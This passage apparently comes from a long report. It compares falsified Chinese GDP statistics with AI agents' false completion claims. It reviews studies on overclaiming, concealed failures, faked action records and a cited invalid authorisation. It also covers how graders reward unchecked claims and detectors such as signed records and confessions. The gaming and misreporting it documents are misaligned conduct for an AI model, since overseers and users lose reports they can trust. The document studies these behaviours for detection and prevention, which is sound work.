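|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 18.4% | 8.7% |
| Value-added tax | 15.1% | 7.5% |
| Electricity, rail freight and trade | 18.8% | 7.7% |

The economist David Dollar, in his comment on the study, noted that nearly all the disagreement between the two methods is in 2010 and 2011. The tax data imply that official growth was greatly exaggerated in those years, while the other indicators suggest it was slightly too low. Dollar suspects that tax policy caused the gap. China had exempted some exports from the tax to help firms through the financial crisis, so exports could recover without producing more tax revenue. He concludes that an overstatement of about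 one percentage point a year is well supported. That figure seems more reliable than 1.8, because the two methods nearly agree from 2012 onward.

The second method also has weaknesses. It treats the figures from before 2008 as accurate, although some provinces were already exaggerating by then. Its results also depend on which measure of output it is used to predict. When Chen and colleagues predict total provincial GDP instead of industrial output, the gap for 2015 exceeds five points, probably because electricity use is a poor guide to a growing service sector.

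Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, which both admitted falsifying their figures, offer a rough test of the tax method. The method suggests that 2015 GDP was overstated by about 9 percent in Liaoning and 15 percent in Inner Mongolia. The provinces' revised figures were lower than the previous year's by about 22 percent in Liaoning and 11 percent in Inner Mongolia. The method therefore identified both provinces but was wrong about which had overstated more. Part of Liaoning's drop may have been real, however, because the province was in recession.

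### Reading night-time light

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compares reported growth with the light satellites record at night. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, and uses Freedom House's index to measure how democratic each is. Martinez asks whether the same increase in light goes with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, without assuming that light measures output exactly.

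Suppose that in democracies a 10 percent increase in light usually goes with reported growth of 3 percent, but an autocracy with the same increase reports 4 percent. The extra point is about the average gap that Martinez finds, since he estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent.

For a single country, that extra point could have an innocent cause. Growth may have come from work that uses little light at night, or cities may have installed lamps that send less light upward. A change of satellite can break the series, as happened in 2010. Statisticians can also underestimate inflation, which makes real growth look too high even if every factory reports honestly.

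In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez tried to rule out such explanations and found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. This timing is the most persuasive evidence in the study, because street lamps and industries do not change much just before an election. Some other difference between autocracies and democracies could still contribute to the gap.

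The 35 percent figure is an average across many countries, not an estimate of how much China exaggerates. Applying it to China anyway would reduce reported growth of 8 percent to about 5.9 percent. Studies of China based on night light have reached different results. According to a participant in the published discussion, Hu and Yao found an overstatement roughly twice as large as Chen and colleagues did. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, however, titled their 2017 paper *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*.

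### Reforms and the cases of 2026

Since 2012 larger firms have entered their figures directly into an online database that the national bureau controls, so that local statisticians cannot alter them. Asia Times (2017) reported that the government also planned to have the bureau calculate GDP centrally by 2020. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the bureau's five-year plan of September 2026 calls for "consolidating" the unified calculation of regional GDP, which implies that it is already in use.

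Central calculation could address an old weakness, which was that the bureau corrected the national total without publishing a correction for each province. It may have done this to avoid embarrassing provincial leaders, some of whom outranked its director. The bureau was also sometimes hostile to outside checks. Eswar Prasad, another economist in the discussion, recalled that two weeks after a senior Chinese official presented his own GDP estimate to the State Council, the bureau wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect such data.

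In December 2023 the party added statistical falsification to its disciplinary rules, and in September 2024 the legislature revised the Statistics Law. Falsification continued after both changes. Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), a July notice, describes inspectors' findings in Zhangzhou and Nanping, two cities in Fujian province. In 2025 some county officials there sent out "guidance numbers" in envelopes, and some filled in firms' figures themselves. The national bureau told the two cities about falsification in three of their counties and districts, but the cities still rated all three "excellent" for the year.

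Xinhua's November 2026 notice of the same title adds cases from Hebei province and the postal service in Heilongjiang, where managers ranked branches monthly or even daily.

| Place | Figure | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changtai, Fujian | Industrial output, January–May 2026 | Officials told some half-idle firms to report at least as much as a year earlier | 28.28% misreported |
| Qing county, Hebei | Online sales, January–August 2026 | Officials had firms overreport and made up payment records for them | Overstated more than threefold |
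| Suning county, Hebei | Investment projects from other provinces, 2025–August 2026 | Local firms took on token outside shareholders, some paying only 1,000 yuan | 17 false projects |
| Heilongjiang postal service | Delivery revenue, 2024–August 2026 | Branches gave discounts but recorded the full price | 87.72 million yuan |

Direct reporting did not prevent the fraud in Fujian, because officials pressured the firms that entered the data. Central calculation has the same limitation, since the bureau can apply its formulas correctly to false figures. These notices can't show how common falsification is, because the party chose which cases to publish and has been running a campaign against falsification since October 2025.

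Some of the penalties also fall on firms, the weaker side. Under rules in force since 1 December 2026, the authorities publish the names of firms guilty of serious statistical dishonesty and keep them public for one to three years, instead of one, according to Xinhua. That gives a firm a reason to refuse to report a false number, but it may have more to fear from the county government that demands one. A *People's Daily* commentary of July 2026 puts much of the blame on assessments that stress size and speed, and calls for penalties for officials who only pretend to correct the problem.

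### When officials know about the check

Nanjing judged its districts partly on foreign trade, using the figures firms declared to customs. Chen and colleagues had considered customs data hard to manipulate because China's trading partners keep their own records of the same trade. But Xinhua reported in September 2026 that some districts in Nanjing had "bought" export figures from other places. If the goods really left China, the national total would be correct and the partners' records would match, even though the Nanjing districts had counted exports from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues use exports by place of origin, which may be harder to reassign.

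Nanjing now checks trade figures against tax and social insurance records. In May its tax office noticed irregularities at one trading company, and the city later removed 85 million yuan of the company's trade from its statistics. Falsifying trade figures is still possible, but it is harder because a district would have to fake several kinds of record at once.

The reliability of revenue figures depends on which level of government keeps the money. Before 2016, a local government that invented 100 yuan of value-added tax had to find the 100 yuan and give 75 of it to the centre. It later had to give up only 50, so inventing the same revenue cost less. Nanning could return the land fees to the companies that had paid them, so inventing that revenue cost very little. Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia all admitted inflating tax revenue as well as GDP, so even a real cost did not always deter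 officials.

None of these cases involves faked electricity or freight figures. To raise them, a county would have to run machines and trains needlessly or persuade the power and railway companies to lie. This is harder than writing a false number on a form, but a leader whose promotion depended on electricity use might still find it worthwhile. Local officials cannot edit American satellite data, though they could raise the readings of night-time light by installing more street lamps. These measures have probably stayed useful partly because few officials' careers depend on them directly.

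Another remedy is to stop rewarding officials for high figures. After a notice in January 2026 exposed false reports of investment from other provinces, Henan stopped collecting the figure and ranking its local governments by it, according to Xinhua. Suning county in neighbouring Hebei still had a target for the same kind of investment and kept inventing projects until August.

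## False completion claims by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent usually finishes a task by sending the user a final report, a short message about what it did and found. Like a Chinese county's output figure, this is a self-report. The software also keeps a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and their results, but it is long and few users read it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that programmers increasingly hand over a task and return to read the report. Other AI agents may rely on the report when they continue the work, so a false statement can mislead them too.

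### Overclaims, mistakes and lies

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to check 240 mathematical proofs. If it opens 74 and says so, it has honestly reported incomplete work. If it reads all 240 and misses an error, it has made a factual mistake. If it opens 74 and says it read all 240, it has overclaimed. This is an overclaim even if the other 166 proofs are correct, because the agent said it had read them and it hadn't.

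A statement is a deliberate lie only if the AI agent also has the information that it is false and makes it in order to mislead. A trajectory can show that a statement is false, but it rarely shows why the agent made it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "deception", but its formal definition requires only that the report indicates success when the trajectory does not. Some of its logs come closer to a lie. One contains the line "Dose found: None", yet the agent went on to report a specific dose. *DecepEval* (2026) finds more deception under conditions meant to induce it than under neutral conditions in all three of its task types. In one run, an agent trying to get a release registered cited an authorisation without disclosing that it was no longer valid.

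### Five long file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaims on tasks that the AI agents could have completed. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five file reviews. Two involve documents, with 240 proofs to check in one and 519 files from which to plan a software team's work in the other. Three involve computer code for a billing service (100 files), cloud infrastructure (100) and a payments service (221). The agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. All the tools worked, and each set of files was small enough for every proprietary model to process at once.

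Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That made 1,140 runs.

A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the results of the AI agent's commands, including searches. Even by this lenient test, AI agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9 percent). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final reports from those runs with the list of unopened files.

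| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Overclaimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
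| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it overclaims or fails to mention that the work was incomplete. In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". AI agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

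Omissions are harder to judge than explicit overclaims. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. An engineer asked to identify the main risks in a large system might also read selectively and not list every unread file. The 80.4 percent figure therefore depends partly on how much disclosure a user expects. The 52.8 percent of incomplete runs with an explicit overclaim do not raise this problem.

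To test the classification, Smyth and colleagues had Opus 4.8 judge each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of the runs. This is good evidence that the judge was consistent, though a systematic error would also have produced matching verdicts.

### What the false reports concealed

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. AI agents that overclaimed missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while those that opened every file missed 32.4 percent. In the infrastructure review, for example, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read every file but left 22 unopened. One of those 22 contained the only planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm.

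The false claims did not themselves cause AI agents to miss defects. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the errors were hardest to spot. But their users knew that part of the work remained.

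In 17.8 percent of the runs in which the AI agent opened every file under review, it read fewer than half of the lines.

The rates should not be applied to AI agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The 1,140 runs covered only five tasks, so they are much better evidence of how these models handle these reviews than of how they handle other kinds of work. However, the rates could be too low for ordinary use if models behave better when they detect a test.

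### Delegating to subagents

An AI agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, other AI agents that report back to it. Its final report then depends partly on the subagents' reports on their own work. To find out how this affects honesty, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. They required subagents in half the reviews and forbade them in the rest.

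| Result | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews, which lowered the share of runs with misleading reports from 46 percent to about 31 percent. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 93.8 percent of the time, up from 80.7 percent without subagents. The increase came from the Claude models. The GPT models' reports on incomplete reviews were already misleading more than 90 percent of the time without subagents.

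The reviews that remained incomplete may have been those with small gaps, which are easier to overlook. The main AI agent may also have believed a subagent that wrongly said it had finished. The experiment counts the main agent's reading and its subagents' reading together, so it does not show which of them first made the false claim. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's published account of the model's abilities and risks, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in Smyth and colleagues).

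AI agents can check claims made by other agents. In one run, Fable 5 divided a review of a payments service among six subagents, then said it had rechecked every serious finding against the code. It reported all four defects planted in the code.

### When the task fails

Earlier tests looked at what AI agents report when a task is impossible or has gone wrong. Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or irrelevant documents. In one group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from a file it could not open. On average, 62.5 percent of the final reports did not mention the problem. In another group, the agent had to download a document that did not exist. In 45 percent of runs, it wrote a fake version and passed it off as the real one. GPT-5 often created a file too, but always labelled the contents as synthetic.

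Some of this concealment came from the instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of reports that hid the failure fell from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent, depending on the model.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested AI agents from eight model families in simulated customer service conversations, where a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 616 of the failures (36 percent), the agent announced success, for instance by confirming a refund that the database did not contain. These cases are about 6 percent of all conversations. They may include honest mistakes, since an agent that accidentally moved a customer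 to the wrong flight and then announced success would also be counted.

False success made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and nearly half in retail, but only 3 percent in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, while in the others only the AI agent could act on it. This is consistent with the idea that independent checks discourage false claims, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis, because only one service allowed such checks and it differed from the others in other ways too.

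Advani also reports a false completion rate of 75.8 percent for failed tasks in simulated phone apps. That figure is a poor guide to current AI agents because it comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and leaves out runs that stopped without declaring a result.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers used AI agents on their own projects rather than on preset test tasks. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's actions. In 22.58 percent of these, the agent had reported its work inaccurately, often by claiming success too early. This figure is a share of objections, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers missed or corrected without comment.

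The share of inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. But the increase is not statistically significant within code editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions became more common over the period and had a higher share of inaccurate reports than code editor sessions (26.66 percent against 20.36), so the change in the mix could account for some of the increase.

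Yang and colleagues sampled reports at random, so their data did not depend on complaints. They took one report from each of several hundred command-line sessions and compared its claims with the session's records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those 162, 100 contained more than one.

This is close to the 35.9 percent of OverclaimBench runs that overclaimed, but the two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if an AI agent says that a repair works without having established it, even if the agent did all the work it described. OverclaimBench would not count that claim. Yang and colleagues also drew their sample from public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and they do not present their results as an estimate for coding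 sessions in general.

Yang and colleagues classified what goes wrong using a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the AI agent had then admitted or corrected. They found these claims through Tang and colleagues' annotations, so the two studies are not independent.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Wrong account of an action, number or test result | 13.3% |
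| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% |
| Real work or evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% |

Some claims belong to more than one type. Overstated success may be so common here partly because users soon notice when a program still fails but can miss a wrong number.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One AI agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another said that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check result was for the old version. In both cases, a user who saw only the passing checks would have had good reason to believe the report.

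Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time (median 5.6 minutes). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the false report.

### Detecting false reports

Users who don't have time to read trajectories could have another model read them, but this worked badly in Advani's study. Given one false success and one real success, the best of five models would rate the false one more suspicious only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models seemed to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. They were more likely to judge a task complete when the agent falsely claimed success than when it honestly admitted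 failure.

A simple program that looked for telltale words and phrases reached about 83 percent on the same measure. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, but half of the conversations it flagged were not false successes.

Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses the newer model GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the agent's trajectory, guided by the team's list of common errors. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

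| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Combined score (macro-F1) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The combined score reflects both missed claims and false alarms, and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. It is not comparable with Advani's measure, but FaithDetector probably did better because it used a stronger model and had to judge only whether the record supports a particular claim, not whether the whole task succeeded.

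Yang and colleagues also wrote the labels used to score the detector, and they warn that the labels and the detector may share errors. Some disagreements between the detector and the annotators were matters of judgement. For example, FaithDetector flagged an AI agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, while the annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The detector also missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, so a report that passes it could still be false.

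### What the developers report

AI companies have begun to measure the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

The company blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6 percent of the model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 overclaimed in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The two tests set different tasks, so both figures could be right, but a low rate for code summaries is little reassurance to someone who needs a long review.

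These rates also describe a model that Anthropic has since upgraded, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A newer model is not necessarily more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. But that finding concerns false claims that someone requested, and nobody asked the agents in OverclaimBench to overclaim.

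## What happens when AI training rewards the claim, and how far the quota comparison holds

AI training can encourage false reports when the grader (the person, program or model that scores an AI agent's work) reads the report but does not check the work. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

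In an invented example, an AI agent makes eight attempts at reviewing a set of files. A grader that sees only the report gives the agent 10 points for claiming a complete review and 6 for admitting a gap. A grader that also checks which files the agent opened gives no points for a false claim.

| What the AI agent did | Attempts | Score from report alone | Difference from average | Score with work checked | Difference from average |
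|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file and said so | 2 | 10 | +1.5 | 10 | +5.25 |
| Read some files and claimed all | 3 | 10 | +1.5 | 0 | −4.75 |
| Read some files and said so | 3 | 6 | −2.5 | 6 | +1.25 |

When the grader sees only the report, training strengthens false claims as much as complete reviews and weakens honest admissions. Complete reviews also take longer, and if one of the two complete reviews ran out of time and scored nothing, they would average 5 points while false claims still scored 10. Training would then favour claiming the work over doing it, even if the AI agent intended no deception. Smyth and colleagues point out that training often gives a single score at the end of an attempt, which can reinforce everything the agent did, including steps that nobody checked.

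### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the analysis, people see only part of what happened, such as a log, and judge an attempt by what they believe probably happened.

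G is the true value of an attempt, and G_obs is the value a person expects after seeing the log. The overestimation error, max(0, G_obs − G), is the amount by which the person overrates the attempt. A model shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average G_obs are both higher than a reference model's.

In the paper's example, an AI agent has installed a driver and can try to install a second program. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11, an openly reported failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. Stopping after the driver is worth 1. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so a person who considers the two equally likely will value that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

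| | Agent reports errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Value the person assigns if it fails | −4 | −2 |
| Average true value | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average value the person assigns | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors makes the true result worse but raises the score from 3.5 to 4.5, so the AI agent learns in training to hide them. The person in this example is already suspicious, but reporting errors would score higher only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83 percent whenever the log showed no errors.

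Greater suspicion can also do harm. If the installation works only 10 percent of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, for a value of 1. But a person who thinks concealment is 90 percent likely will value the silent log that stopping leaves at −4.4. Trying the installation openly has an average value of −2.5, which is worse than the true value of stopping but better than the person's estimate of it, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value so that people underrate the work less.

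Their theorem covers cases where each outcome always produces the same log and where the model that looks best to people is not truly the best, and vice versa. In these cases, the best-looking model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The theorem does not establish how often real training meets these conditions. It also does not cover what an AI agent tells people directly. The same incentive should apply there, because a false final report is an even simpler way to change what a person believes, but the theorem does not prove this.

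Lang and colleagues also simulated training that accounted for what the person could see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases. It failed in the example above because the person's judgements did not contain enough information to show that hiding errors was worse.

### Evidence from training

OpenAI has said something like this happened to o3, a model it released in 2025. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves weight, but comparing two versions trained with different graders would provide stronger evidence.

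*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related effect in a model that simulates software by predicting what a program would return to an AI agent. A judge model scored these predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy. During training, the simulator learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. Its developers responded partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that checked for correct answers. The simulator was not reporting on its own work, so this is better evidence about what judge models reward than about overclaiming by models that do report on their own work.

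Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the incentive directly. In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a short program was correct. The answer "correct" earned a reward, b, without any check, so the model could call a buggy program correct and still earn b. The answer "buggy" earned a reward, r, only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail.

If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer earns p × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive if p × r was greater than b. One model succeeded 73.5 percent of the time before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in runs where the honest answer initially earned more than the bluff, but it did in many of the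 runs below the threshold. They define collapse as honest answers on 20 percent or less of the relevant test items.

Another experiment rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as the checker had at the start. On logic puzzles where the honest answer earned slightly less reward than the bluff, all four runs with the real checker recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honesty, while all four with random rewards collapsed. With the real checker, the model could earn more reward by getting better at the puzzles, until honesty earned more than bluffing.

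After honesty collapsed in one set of puzzles, a simple analysis of the model's internal activity could still distinguish true answers from false ones. The model therefore still had the relevant information when it gave false answers. The experiments used small models and short tasks, so the exact thresholds may not apply to commercial AI agents.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise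 and used the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. The same was true in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's supposed preference also had more influence on average, although the increase was less clear in some tests. The model's response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed little during training.

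This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to its grader. It is weaker evidence of why o3 made false claims, because the documents were invented and the experiment did not examine the real graders. The experiment also covered a single training run and mostly short tasks.

### A rival explanation

A model could also learn to overclaim without ever being rewarded for a false report. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so a statement like "I read every file" would always have been true. A model that had learned to finish the work would then have scored the same as one that had learned to say it was finished, and the difference would appear only later, on a long and tedious task.

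Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A well-known example, which Højmark and colleagues mention, is a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both behaviors earned the same reward.

Developers could start by looking at their training records. If graders rewarded false reports, the records should contain many such reports with high scores, whereas the rival explanation predicts almost none. A more decisive experiment would give three copies of one model the same amount of training:

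- Copy A does only short tasks, and the developers remove every attempt with a false report.
- Copy B also does long tasks, with a grader that reads only the report.
- Copy C does the same long tasks as B, with a grader that compares the report with the trajectory.

All three would then review large new sets of files. If A overclaimed as often as B, rewards for false reports would not be needed to explain the problem. If B overclaimed much more than A, the grader would be an important cause, and C would show how much checking helps.

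Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and both could be partly right. OpenAI's account of o3 and the experiments with small models make it likely that rewards for unchecked claims are part of the cause, but they do not show how large a part.

Some false reports may simply come from careless reading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to approve the proof. When it did, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step was justified, although the faulty one had no justification. The model seems to have described the proof it expected to find. Changing the reward might not prevent such errors unless the training tasks also required careful reading.

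### Grading the work as well as the report

A grader that compares reports with trajectories should remove the advantage of a false claim, but only if it judges them accurately. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell from the trajectory alone that an AI agent had gamed a test. The model was right 36.4 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even with a majority vote over three judgments per trajectory, it missed 65 percent of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate ones.

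The detector that Yang and colleagues built did much better at the narrower task of checking whether the record supports a particular statement. The record of an AI agent's actions can usually show whether the agent opened a file. It is less useful for deciding whether the agent deserved its score, because that can depend on how the test works.

The AI agent must also be unable to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their actions. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

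*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a way to protect the record of an AI agent's actions. A program outside the agent's reach signs an entry for each action, so any later change is detectable. Another program calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the system, and ignores the agent's own account unless the record supports it. In one task, the agent has to write code and report the results of 17 tests. Every correct solution fails one of them, so an honest report must say that the tests failed. If the agent says they passed, it scores zero even if its code is right.

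Ghosh also tests the graders before using them. Honest solutions must score 1, and 40 scripted attempts to cheat must score 0. In another task, AI agents had to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models broke this rule in 11 of 24 runs, and a grader that checked only the final state would not have detected it. When the instructions restated the rule at the relevant step, there were no violations in 24 runs. These results come from testing finished models, so they do not show whether training with signed records makes reports more honest. Ghosh's company licenses such tasks commercially.

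### Rewarding admissions of failure

After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that they had failed, according to Smyth and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews ended in a misleading report, and 48.4 percent explicitly claimed a complete review. The training was not enough to prevent misleading reports in this kind of work. It may still have helped, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Unlike the training tasks, the file reviews could be completed, and a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not admit that it stopped early.

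Rewarding admissions of failure can encourage false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for answering "I don't know" to school mathematics problems, without checking whether it could have solved them. Before this training, the model's answers were right about 70 percent of the time. By their rule, "I don't know" should earn less than about 70 percent of the reward for a correct answer, or the model may learn to stop trying. Soviet farms had a similar motive to report a poor crop, because it reduced the grain they owed. A grader therefore needs to verify that a task is impossible before rewarding an AI agent for saying so.

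Large rewards for finding faults also led two code models to eventually call about half of all correct programs buggy. An honest bug report initially earned, on average, three times as much reward as the unchecked answer "correct".

### Separate confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without changing the reward for the task. After answering, the model writes a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward its answer earned and can earn another for admitting the cheating.

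OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions 20 percent of the time, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of its violations.

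*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessing is usually easier than maintaining a lie. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool the grader has the higher expected reward. If the model lies again in its confession, it might fool the confession grader half the time too. But an honest confession can point to evidence, so it may convince that grader more often and have the higher expected reward.

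An experiment in which the same deliberately weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions supports this. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the failures. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. In most of the tests, the model admitted misbehavior more clearly after training. The results got worse in a test of deliberate underperformance, mainly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

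Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. OpenAI found that nearly all the cases that confessions missed involved unclear instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. A confession would therefore probably miss an overclaim by an AI agent that had wrongly accepted a subagent's report. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

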